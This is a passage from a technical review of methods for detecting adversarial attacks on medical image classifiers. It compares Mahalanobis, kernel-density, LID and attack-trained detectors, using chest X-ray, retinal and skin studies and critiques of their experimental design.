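With too few images, the matrix has no inverse and the score does not exist. A set of n images can vary around its mean in at most n − 1 independent directions, so 1,024 features require at least 1,025 images, which rules out many medical datasets. With somewhat more images the inverse exists but is unreliable. The reason is easiest to see when D² is written in terms of principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another:

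D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / vᵢ

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and vᵢ is the variance of clean images along it. In the two-feature example, the directions are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. Both deviations have a squared length of 2, so the scores are 2/1.8 = 1.11 and 2/0.2 = 10, as before. Because the score divides by the variance, errors in the smallest variances do the most damage. If the estimate for one direction is ten times too small, that direction counts ten times too much.

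Li and Zhu regularise S by adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry, which adds λ to every vᵢ and stops any of them from coming too close to zero. With λ = 0.1, the two scores in the example become 1.05 and 6.67, and the cut-off of 5.99 still separates them. With λ = 0.5, they become 0.87 and 2.86, and the detector misses the second image, even if the designer resets the cut-off to keep 95% of clean images again. A very large λ makes the score proportional to the squared Euclidean distance, which ignores correlation. Detection therefore depends on λ, but Li and Zhu do not report the value they used.

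Another remedy is to use fewer features. The 128-unit layer of Ma and colleagues needs only 8,256 entries. Designers can also project the features onto a few principal directions. They usually keep the directions with the largest variance, but that is risky here, as the next part explains.

The Gaussian density is also difficult to compute directly. For a 1,024-dimensional vector, it contains the factor (2π)⁻⁵¹², about 10⁻⁴⁰⁹, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Li and Zhu avoid this by taking logarithms and splitting the matrix into Cholesky factors, S = RRᵀ, where R has only zeros above its diagonal. Solving Ru = f − μ from the top row down then gives D² as the squared length of u, without computing S⁻¹.

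In the example, R has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For the deviation (1, −1), the first row gives u₁ = 1. The second gives 0.8 + 0.6u₂ = −1, so u₂ = −3, and D² = 1 + 9 = 10. The log-density is

log p(f) = −½ [2 Σᵢ log Rᵢᵢ + ‖u‖² + d log 2π]

Only ‖u‖² differs from one image to the next, so ranking images by log-density is the same as ranking them by distance. The formula printed in Li and Zhu's paper lacks the logarithm before Rᵢᵢ, but this does not change the ranking because the term is the same for every image.

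### Why the distance works

Lee and colleagues presented their score as a kind of prediction confidence, in which the classifier should be unsure about an image far from every class mean. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted this because it is implausible that all classes share the same covariance. A softmax classifier compares directions, so the features of each class tend to stretch outwards from the centre in a different direction, which gives the classes different covariances.

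In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features in its last hidden layer, the nine principal directions with the most variance held about 70% of the total. A simple classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512. A classifier that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

For detection it was the other way round. With house numbers as the anomalies, the class-wise score had these AUROCs:

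| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 88.09% |
| Other 503 | 94.05% |

Nearly all of the detection comes from directions that contribute almost nothing to classification. Euclidean distance, which gives these directions little weight, reached only 89.33%. The single-Gaussian score, which ignores the classes, matched the class-wise score at 93.92%, so images like the halfway one in the earlier example seem to be rare, at least among house numbers.

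The evidence for attacks is similar but less direct. FGSM images also varied more than clean ones along the low-variance directions. In 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, removing the first nine directions from the single-Gaussian score changed its AUROC by less than two percentage points. But these detectors combined several layers with weights fitted to attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the last hidden layer. The single-Gaussian score also did much worse than the class-wise score for DeepFool on a classifier with 100 classes, with an AUROC of 73.5% against 85.3%.

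This helps answer the earlier worry that an altered healthy image could land among the feature vectors of diseased ones. An attack has to move the features along the directions that separate the diagnoses. Clean images vary a lot along those directions, so the movement may look like an ordinary difference between patients. The attack is probably detectable because it also shifts the features in other directions, where clean images vary little and which the attacker had no reason to control.

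The same weighting also makes the score miss some anomalies. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on images with unexpected marks, such as ink on the skin next to a lesion. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. They attribute this gap to colour differences lying mostly along high-variance directions, which the score discounts. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was 0.47, and removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors.

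Anthony and colleagues found a milder version of this in chest X-rays. On a classifier trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about six percentage points of AUROC. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect. An attacker who knew this could try to confine the disturbance to high-variance directions, although none of these experiments involved an attack.

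A high score also does not mean that the diagnosis is wrong. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based scores are better than confidence-based scores at finding unusual images but worse at predicting the classifier's errors. One would expect this if the signal in feature-based scores comes from directions that the classifier barely uses.

### Attacked chest X-rays

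Li and Zhu ran the clearest test so far of a detector fitted only to clean medical images. They trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, split 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They then fitted a single Gaussian to the 1,024 features of the last hidden layer and set the threshold to keep 95% of the training images.

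For the test, they altered each of 1,000 clean images with four attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM (momentum iterative method), which carries part of each gradient over to the next step. They used an ε of 0.02 for the white-box attacks and 0.05 for the black-box attacks, where the substitute model was a ResNet-50. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 5 and 13 grey levels.

Li and Zhu report F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

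F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacked images flagged, FP the number of clean images flagged and FN the number of attacked images missed. If the detector flags all 1,000 attacked images and 50 of the clean ones, F1 is 2,000/2,050, or about 0.975. That is the white-box result for every iterative attack. Assuming that the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% throughout, the other F1 scores can be converted to detection rates in the same way.

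| Attack | White-box F1 | Implied detection rate | Black-box F1 | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.936 | 92% | 0.958 | 97% |
| BIM | 0.975 | 100% | 0.924 | 90% |
| PGD | 0.975 | 100% | 0.903 | 86% |
| MIM | 0.975 | 100% | 0.957 | 96% |

Li and Zhu give a system without a detector an F1 of 0.5, although the formula gives 0 for a system that flags nothing. They may have used a version of F1 that equals accuracy. The detection rates implied by the two versions differ by at most a percentage point.

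Two other clean-only detectors did worse on the same features. An isolation forest, which scores an image by how few random splits separate it from the rest, had an F1 of 0.874 against white-box iterative attacks. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean data, had 0.931. Each detector had the same score against BIM, PGD and MIM, which suggests that both also caught every attack and that only false alarms lowered their F1, on roughly a quarter and a seventh of the clean images respectively. Against black-box PGD, their F1 fell to 0.735 and 0.754. The Gaussian detector therefore seems to have caught more of these attacks while raising fewer false alarms.

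The table shows that FGSM was the hardest attack to detect in the white-box setting and the easiest in the black-box setting, the reversal described earlier. Li and Zhu's explanation is that iterative attacks mainly disturb the network that supplied the gradients, which fits the figures for BIM and PGD. It also fits those for MIM, whose momentum makes its changes less specific to one network. In the black-box setting, MIM was almost as easy to detect as FGSM.

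Another cause may be the overall size of the change. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, whereas the steps of an iterative attack can partly cancel, so an iterative attack often changes the image less in total at the same ε. Li and Zhu did not measure the disturbance in the real network's features, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The rise in FGSM's detection rate from 92% to 97% may reflect the larger ε in the black-box setting.

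Black-box PGD attacks were harder to detect than white-box ones, but they were also less harmful. Without a detector, the classifier's average AUC on the mixture of clean and attacked images was 0.741 under black-box PGD and 0.616 under white-box PGD. The classifier may therefore have correctly diagnosed some of the attacked images that the detector missed.

Under white-box iterative attacks, the classifier's AUC on the images the detector let through was 0.820, slightly above its 0.817 on clean images alone. Li and Zhu suggest that the detector also removed clean images that were hard to classify. The difference of 0.003 is far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.089 they report, so the two AUCs are best treated as equal.

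### Which layer to use

Li and Zhu used the last hidden layer, as many others do. Anthony and Kamnitsas show that this layer can work badly for detecting anomalies that are not attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays that showed no pacemakers or other devices, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect X-rays with pacemakers. In a second test, they trained the network on men's X-rays and used women's as the anomalies.

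| Features used | Pacemakers (AUROC) | Women's X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All except the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Best group of layers | 76.1% | 70.8% |

Including the last hidden layer in the sum made detection worse. The groups in the bottom row are stretches of the network between the points where it reduces the resolution. To stop one layer from dominating its group, Anthony and Kamnitsas standardise each layer's score before adding:

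group score = Σ_ℓ (D_ℓ − m_ℓ) / s_ℓ

where D_ℓ is the Mahalanobis score at layer ℓ, and m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of that score on the training images. This requires only clean data.

The best group depends on the anomaly. Pacemakers stood out most in the fourth and deepest group, and women's X-rays in the third. In tests with artificial marks, a grey square and a white ring were also easiest to detect at different depths, and the layer weights that worked best for one made the other harder to detect. Finding the best layer requires examples of the anomaly, so the last two rows of the table are upper limits rather than results a hospital could expect.

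Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running one detector per group and flagging an image if any detector flags it. On pacemakers and women's X-rays together, this had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and anomalous images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They tuned the thresholds on the anomalies themselves, so this figure is also an upper limit. False alarms also add up across detectors, so four independent detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 18.5% of clean images.

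The 57.1% is consistent with Li and Zhu's results. A classifier can recognise pleural effusion without keeping information about a pacemaker, so that information may well be lost by the last hidden layer. An attack that changes the diagnosis has to change that layer, though the attack may be easier to detect in other layers. When Lee and colleagues compared layers of a network trained on photographs, earlier layers often separated DeepFool images from clean ones better than the final features did. The last hidden layer is a reasonable place to look for attacks, but a detector that uses only that layer should not be expected to catch unusual clean images as well.

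### Transformers and foundation models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Some use a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. The Mahalanobis score also works on the features of these newer classifiers, but how well it works varies a great deal.

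In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers trained on everyday photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, the Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of unusual ones on the first transformer and 31.3% on the second, although the first was the better classifier. They traced the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors. In the first transformer, these lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance, and images with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether they were unusual or not.

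Their correction is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

f′ = f / ‖f‖

In the first transformer, dividing by the length roughly halved the mismatch between the classes' own variances and the shared ones, from 0.26 to 0.12 on their measure. Detection improved consistently across 44 networks. The step takes almost no computation, but it should be tested separately on attacks before anyone adds it to a medical detector, because it discards any signal in the length. In the stress test by Yao and colleagues, an attack multiplied the average feature value of retinal images more than fivefold. If all the features grew by the same factor, dividing by the length would hide the change completely.

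A detector's results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to its results on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and concluded that choosing a detector by its ranking on photographs would probably lead to poor results.

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tested the length-corrected score on medical images, using features from networks that had no medical training. With one small transformer, the AUROC was 93.1% for telling children's chest X-rays from adults', but only 57.2% for detecting unfamiliar types of skin lesion, with 1,535 training images. The score generally performed worse with networks that had 768 features than with those that had 384, which Di Salvo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating the covariance. This is plausible, because the number of distinct entries in the covariance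 matrix rises from 73,920 to 295,296.

Their own method first trains a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress clean feature vectors and reconstruct them. It then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error r = f − f̂, where f̂ is the reconstructed vector:

score = rᵀ S_r⁻¹ r

with S_r the covariance of these errors on clean images. The average AUROC over five tests rose only from 85.3% to 86.0%, but the method held up better on the larger networks. In microscope images of tissue, Di Salvo and colleagues also found that unusual images stood out more along the low-variance directions of the error than along the high-variance ones, by a factor of 1.64. This extends Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding to medical images, although for distribution shifts and not for attacks.

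Recent evidence on attacks is less favourable to the Mahalanobis score. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. Their own detector adds random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. They report that the Mahalanobis score was less accurate on every network and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures for it. On the transformer, they computed it at only one layer to save computation.

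The way they ran the attacks also favours the noise detector. Their iterative attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which leaves an image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back. Li and Zhu's attacks had no such stopping rule, and an attack that continues after the flip tends to move the features further from those of clean images. A distance score is weakest against an attack that stops early, so its near-perfect results on chest X-rays may owe much to the lack of a stopping rule.

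## Neighbour scores, density scores and detectors trained on attacks

The Mahalanobis score can be misleading if the clean images of one diagnosis form separate clusters, for instance because two scanner models produce different-looking images. A feature vector halfway between the clusters would then get a low anomaly score, although no clean image lies near it.

Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) avoid this problem by comparing a new image with individual clean images. A third method trains a classifier to tell clean feature vectors from attacked ones. In 2019, Ma and colleagues tried all three on medical images, and two of them separated clean and adversarial images almost perfectly. Parts of the experiment's design make those results look stronger than they are.

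### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed scoring an image by how densely clean images surround it in the last hidden layer:

KD(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖f − fᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here f is the feature vector of the new image, f₁ to fₙ are the feature vectors of the clean training images that have the diagnosis the classifier gave the new image, and σ is a setting called the bandwidth. A clean image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are close to f and almost 0 if they are far away. Low density is suspicious, so the anomaly score is −log KD(f). If an attack makes the classifier diagnose a healthy retina as diseased, the detector compares the image with clean images of diseased retinas, whose features may be different.

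The preprint by Ma and colleagues omits the minus sign from this formula. Without it, a clean image at a distance of 2σ would add e⁴ ≈ 55 to the sum instead of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02, and the most isolated images would have the highest density. Anyone implementing the score should use the original version.

Suppose σ is 2 and a new image is compared with four clean images. If they lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the new image, the density is (0.779 + 0.368 + 0.105 + 0.018)/4 = 0.32. If they lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, the density is 0.035, about a ninth as large.

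The bandwidth σ controls how much each clean image contributes to the density. If σ is very small, only the nearest clean image contributes noticeably, and ordinary images that fall in the gaps between clean images get a low density. All clean images contribute almost equally when σ is very large. At σ = 20, the two densities in the example are 0.982 and 0.966, and the score ranks images almost exactly as Euclidean distance from the mean would, so comparing against individual images adds almost nothing.

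Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth σ that makes the clean training images most likely, which requires no attacks. The calculation has to leave each image out of its own density, or the best σ would be zero. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead chose the σ that best detected attacks. Their values were 0.26 for CIFAR-10 photographs, 1.0 for house numbers and 3.79 for handwritten digits, so copying a bandwidth from one classifier to another is not safe.

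### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, or 2². In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues estimate it around a feature vector from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest clean neighbours, in increasing order:

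LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, so LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, the mean is −0.080 and LID is about 12.5. The second LID is higher because the distances are nearly equal, as they tend to be in a high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

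LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7. It can therefore distinguish points that have the same density. Ma, Li and colleagues construct two points with the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but with LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

They argue that attacks raise LID because clean images vary in relatively few ways and so lie near a low-dimensional surface. An attack can change every pixel, which pushes the image off that surface in directions in which clean images do not vary. LID might also rise for a simpler reason. From far enough away, all the points in a group are at nearly the same distance. Adding 100 to each distance in the first example raises LID from 1.7 to 69, so a high value may only mean that the image is a distant outlier.

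The full detector computes LID at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. Logistic regression then combines the layer scores into one. The regression is trained on attacked images, so this is an attack-trained detector. The training set also includes images with random noise, labelled as not attacked, so that the detector does not learn to flag noise. Ma, Li and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from 100 images are unstable, and a batch of 1,000 improved detection.

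On CIFAR-10, LID was better than kernel density against all five attacks they tried. Both scores did much worse when an iterative attack stopped as soon as it succeeded:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Kernel density (AUROC) | LID (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, stopping at the first wrong answer | 68.38% | 82.51% |
| BIM, continuing for 50 steps | 98.70% | 99.78% |

This supports the suspicion that near-perfect detection of iterative attacks depends partly on the attacks continuing after the diagnosis has flipped. A real attacker has no reason to continue past that point, so a medical detector should be tested both on attacks that stop there and on attacks that continue.

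Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested LID on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They used attacks that made the classifier wrong with different levels of confidence, and attacks computed on another network. LID was also ineffective against the attacks from another network, which is a serious weakness in a medical setting, where an outsider may have only a substitute model.

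### Classifiers trained on attacked feature vectors

An attack-trained detector can also skip the distance calculation:

1. Attack a set of clean images and keep the originals.
2. Run both versions through the frozen diagnostic classifier and record their feature vectors.
3. Train a second classifier to label each vector "clean" or "attacked", and use its confidence in "attacked" as the anomaly score.

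Ma and colleagues gave the 128 numbers from the last hidden layer to a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the label. They also reduced each of these features to a few levels and gave the result to a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the two groups.

A detector trained on attacks learns a boundary between clean images and those attacks, but not how unusual a vector is. If one feature is around 0 for clean images and around 5 for the training attacks, the detector might put its threshold at 2.5. A new attack that moves the feature to −5 would then pass as clean. A Mahalanobis score would flag both the new attack and the known ones, because they are equally far from the clean images.

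Ma, Li and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 with a detector based on uncertainty, meaning how much the classifier's output varies over 50 runs with random units switched off. After training on a one-step gradient attack, the detector had an AUROC of 2.65% against BIM with a fixed number of steps, so it nearly always ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. BIM had pushed the images so far past the decision boundary that the classifier's output varied less than it does for clean images.

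The LID detector did better under the same change of attack. Its AUROC against the fixed-step BIM was 91.61%, compared with 99.78% when it was trained on that attack. The corresponding figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack were 93.32% and 98.94%. These drops are moderate, but the uncertainty result shows that good performance on familiar attacks doesn't guarantee good performance on others.

### The medical experiment

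Ma and colleagues tested the detectors on their classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They excluded the images that had trained the classifiers, then used about 80% of the rest to train the detectors and 20% to test them. The test sets had 2,129 retinal images, 1,677 X-rays and 107 skin images. They ran four white-box attacks on the images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, and trained and tested each detector on the same attack. Logistic regression converted the kernel density and LID scores into a final score.

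The table gives the AUROC in per cent. "Raw features" is the random forest, and "reduced features" is the SVM.

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Retina | LID | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| Retina | Raw features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Retina | Reduced features | 98.87 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
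| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
| Chest X-ray | Raw features | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chest X-ray | Reduced features | 87.63 | 96.35 | 92.07 | 99.16 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Skin | LID | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |
| Skin | Raw features | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
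| Skin | Reduced features | 86.53 | 89.27 | 95.45 | 93.92 |

Kernel density and raw features scored above 98% in every test. LID was clearly weaker against FGSM, and on skin images it was not much better than guessing. On everyday photographs, by contrast, LID was better than kernel density. One possible reason for the difference is that attacks move medical features a long way, which lowers the density directly, while LID uses only the ratios between distances. But the two detectors also use different layers, so the experiment cannot show whether this explanation is right.

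The kernel density result is encouraging for detectors trained only on clean images. Logistic regression on a single number can reverse the order of the images but cannot otherwise change it, so the density must have separated clean from attacked images without help from the attacked training images. The bandwidth may still have depended on attacks. Ma and colleagues say only that they set it as in the original papers, which chose it in different ways.

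The skin result is much less certain than its score of 100% makes it seem. A detector that raises no false alarms on 107 clean images could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 2.8%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 1,677 images, that limit is 0.18%.

Attacking only correctly diagnosed images is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing by altering an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether the clean comparison images also exclude misdiagnosed ones. If they do, that is a problem, because a hospital's detector will also receive misdiagnosed images, which may well have unusual features and cause more false alarms.

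On chest X-rays, the detectors may also have relied on the predicted diagnosis rather than on signs of tampering. The classifier's high accuracy but low AUC suggests that most of the images were healthy. If 95% of the correctly diagnosed images were healthy and every attack flipped the diagnosis, flagging every "diseased" result would catch 95% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best AUROCs are too high for this to be the whole explanation, but a better test would compare attacked and clean images with the same predicted diagnosis.

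The paper also does not state ε for the detection experiment. This matters because *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023), a study of cancer imaging, found that larger perturbations were easier to detect with every detector tested.

### The perfect transfer results

Ma and colleagues then trained detectors on FGSM or PGD and tested them on the other three attacks. The AUROC was 100% in all 18 combinations of images and attacks. They conclude that detectors trained on one attack transfer well to unforeseen attacks.

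This experiment cannot support that conclusion. The detectors were trained on attacked versions of all the images, from both the training and the test set, and then tested on the same images with only the attack changed. The detectors had apparently already seen the test's clean feature vectors with the label "clean", and a random forest can memorise such examples.

The scores suggest this problem. On skin images, the raw-feature detector had an AUROC of 98.65% to 99.78% when tested on new images with a familiar attack. An unfamiliar attack is unlikely to be easier to detect, yet the reported AUROC rose to 100%. It is unclear which detector produced that result, because the text names the reduced features and the table's caption names the raw ones. If it was the reduced-feature detector, the increase on skin images is even larger, from between 86.53% and 95.45% to 100%.

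A fair test would use images and an attack that the detector was not trained on. Ma, Li and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10, and the detector transferred well but imperfectly.

### Data, cost and patient privacy

Unlike the Mahalanobis score, kernel density has no fixed minimum number of images, but it needs training images that cover each diagnosis well. If a rare disease has only 30 training images, a clean image of that disease can easily fall in a gap between them. LID compares each image with only 100 clean images at a time, but it needs attacked images to set the layer weights.

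The designer of a detector trained on attacks can usually generate enough examples by attacking all the available clean images, though this takes computation. Running 40 steps of BIM on the 8,515 retinal images set aside for training would need about 340,000 gradient calculations. Getting enough variety is harder, because nobody can generate examples of an attack that does not exist yet.

These detectors add little computation per image if they read only a small layer. With 128 features, comparing a retinal image with all 75,397 training images would take about 9.7 million multiplications, far fewer than the roughly four billion ResNet-50 needs to process the image. LID can be more demanding because it reads every layer. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers per image, so a reference batch of 100 images would take 321 megabytes for that layer alone, unless the designer averages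 the feature maps first.

The data a detector stores may also affect patient privacy. The Mahalanobis score with one overall mean needs 8,384 numbers for 128 features, all pooled over many patients. Kernel density keeps a separate vector for every training image, about 39 megabytes for the retinal set, and a company selling the detector would have to send those vectors to every hospital. Finlayson and colleagues note that the images themselves can often identify a patient. These papers do not test whether 128 features are enough to do so, but it would be prudent to treat the vectors as patient data. A random forest stores thresholds instead of vectors, while an SVM with a curved boundary keeps some of its training vectors.

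### Comparing the layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer passes an image through a series of similar blocks, so a detector can compare the diagnoses that different blocks imply. Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) built such a detector in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* and tested it on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They found that attacks barely affect the features of the early blocks.

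SEViT attaches a small diagnostic classifier to each of the first few blocks. *SEDA* (2023), a later method based on SEViT, explains that these classifiers read the patch tokens, the vectors that represent individual parts of the image. If the early classifiers give a 10% probability of disease and the final one gives 99%, the disagreement suggests an attack. Training the small classifiers requires only clean images with known diagnoses. However, the attacker in these experiments knew the diagnostic model but not the defence.

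Two other detectors for transformers use attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. *ViTGuard* (2024) hides some patches, reconstructs them from the rest and checks for changes. It reports that attention maps and the class token, a summary vector for the whole image, are better for detection than the layer outputs that most detectors use. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on attention patterns and reports an AUROC above 95% against six attacks. Both studies used general image classifiers, so the detectors' value for medical images is untested.

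Any score based on distances between a transformer's feature vectors may be unreliable. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) used gradients to alter medical images imperceptibly until their feature vectors matched those of very different images. Kernel density and LID would score such an image like the clean images whose features it matched. SEViT might still detect a mismatch between blocks, unless the attacker also controlled the features in those blocks.

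### Replacing the classifier

A detector that uses a network's internal features may stop working when a hospital updates its diagnostic software, because the update changes those features. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved detectors to a new network without adapting them and tested them on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and another set of everyday photographs. The detectors' average AUROC was 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

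Their method summarises four stages of the network as vectors of 128 numbers, called nodes, and trains a detector on the nodes and the similarities between them. When a new network arrives, that detector stays fixed. A small correction step adjusts each new node v to fit what the detector expects:

v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

where u is the corresponding node from the old network for the same image and R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps each correction between −0.1 and 0.1.

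*GraphRectify* had an average AUROC of 87.7% against attacks that took the detector into account, with ε at eight grey levels, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. *GraphRectify* also has to run the old network alongside the new one for every image, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of under four points.

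None of the tests used medical images or transformers. A clean-only detector can be updated more simply by running the clean images through the new network and recomputing the means, covariance or stored vectors. This requires access to the clean images, so a hospital or company should keep a set for this purpose.

### A second network as verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a copy of the classifier to check its answers. The anomaly score is

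A(x) = 1 − q(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the classifier's answer and q is the probability that the verifier gives it. If the classifier answers "diseased" and the verifier gives this a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7.

The verifier trains on attacks that fool the classifier and are also designed to fool the verifier. A further term in the attack makes the image's internal activations resemble a "signature" of the wrong class. The signature consists of the typical values of up to 256 activations that distinguish genuine members of that class from attacked images. After training, detection requires one pass through each network and does not use the signatures.

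At a false-alarm rate of about 5% on three sets of everyday images, the verifier missed 51% to 57% of attacks that targeted both networks and changed each pixel by at most eight grey levels. Its AUROC was 79% to 81%. Four simpler detectors, including a version of the Mahalanobis score, missed about 97% or more of the attacks that targeted them directly.

This advantage comes from training on attacks that target the verifier. Without that training, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.98%. Removing the signatures instead raised it from 79.1% to 83.2%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Even the full verifier missed about 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on two of the three image sets when the limit applied to the overall length of the change instead of to each pixel. No one has yet tested the verifier on medical images.

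### Ignoring the internal layers

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid depending on a particular image classifier by measuring the image itself. They compute 51 numbers, most of which describe brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and the balance of coarse and fine detail. A small classifier trained on clean and attacked images then uses these numbers to detect attacks.

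The detector classified 97.8% to 99.85% of images correctly when tested on the attack used in training. With other attacks, accuracy fell as low as 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. The AUROC in that test was still 99.2%, so the score ranked almost all the attacked images above the clean ones, but the threshold learned from Carlini–Wagner images was wrong for DAmageNet.

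Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate clean and adversarial images, but it covers only one clean image and its altered version, and a straight boundary can separate any two distinct points. The experiments are better evidence, but they used everyday photographs. Accuracy on another type of attack was 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation and 86.8% when it was limited to 16 grey levels. Attacks on medical classifiers can succeed with a perturbation of one grey level, which may leave very little to detect in measurements of the image itself.

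### Choosing a method

The Mahalanobis score and kernel density are sensible first choices for a medical classifier, because both need only clean images and have done well on chest X-rays. A detector trained on attacks is worth adding if it catches attacks that these two miss, on new images and at the same overall false-alarm rate.

| Method | Attacked images needed | Patient-derived data kept | Medical test | When to consider it |
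|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | No | Means and covariance | Yes | As a first choice, with enough clean images to estimate the covariance |
| Kernel density | No, if clean images set the bandwidth | One vector per training image | Yes | When clean images form several clusters and storing their vectors is acceptable |
| LID | Yes, for the layer weights | Features of a reference batch at every layer | Yes | As an extra score only, since it was weak against FGSM |
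| Classifier on feature vectors | Yes | None for a random forest, some vectors for many SVMs | Yes | To catch known attacks, alongside a clean-only score |
| SEViT | No, for its small classifiers | None | Yes | When the diagnostic model is a vision transformer |
| *GraphRectify* | Yes | None | No | When an attack-trained detector must move to a new network and the old one can keep running |
| Verifier from *Learning to Verify* | Yes, made during training | None | No | When attackers may know about the detector and a second network is affordable |
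| *FeatureLens* | Yes | A clean reference set | No | When the classifier's internal layers are inaccessible |

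## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

Any detection score needs a threshold above which the detector holds an image back. Attacks are too rare and varied to guide the choice, so designers usually decide how many false alarms the hospital can tolerate and derive the threshold from clean images. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that new images resemble the clean images used to set the threshold, and a hospital's scanners, software and patients keep changing.

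### Choosing the threshold

1. Divide the clean images into a fitting set, a calibration set and a test set, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.
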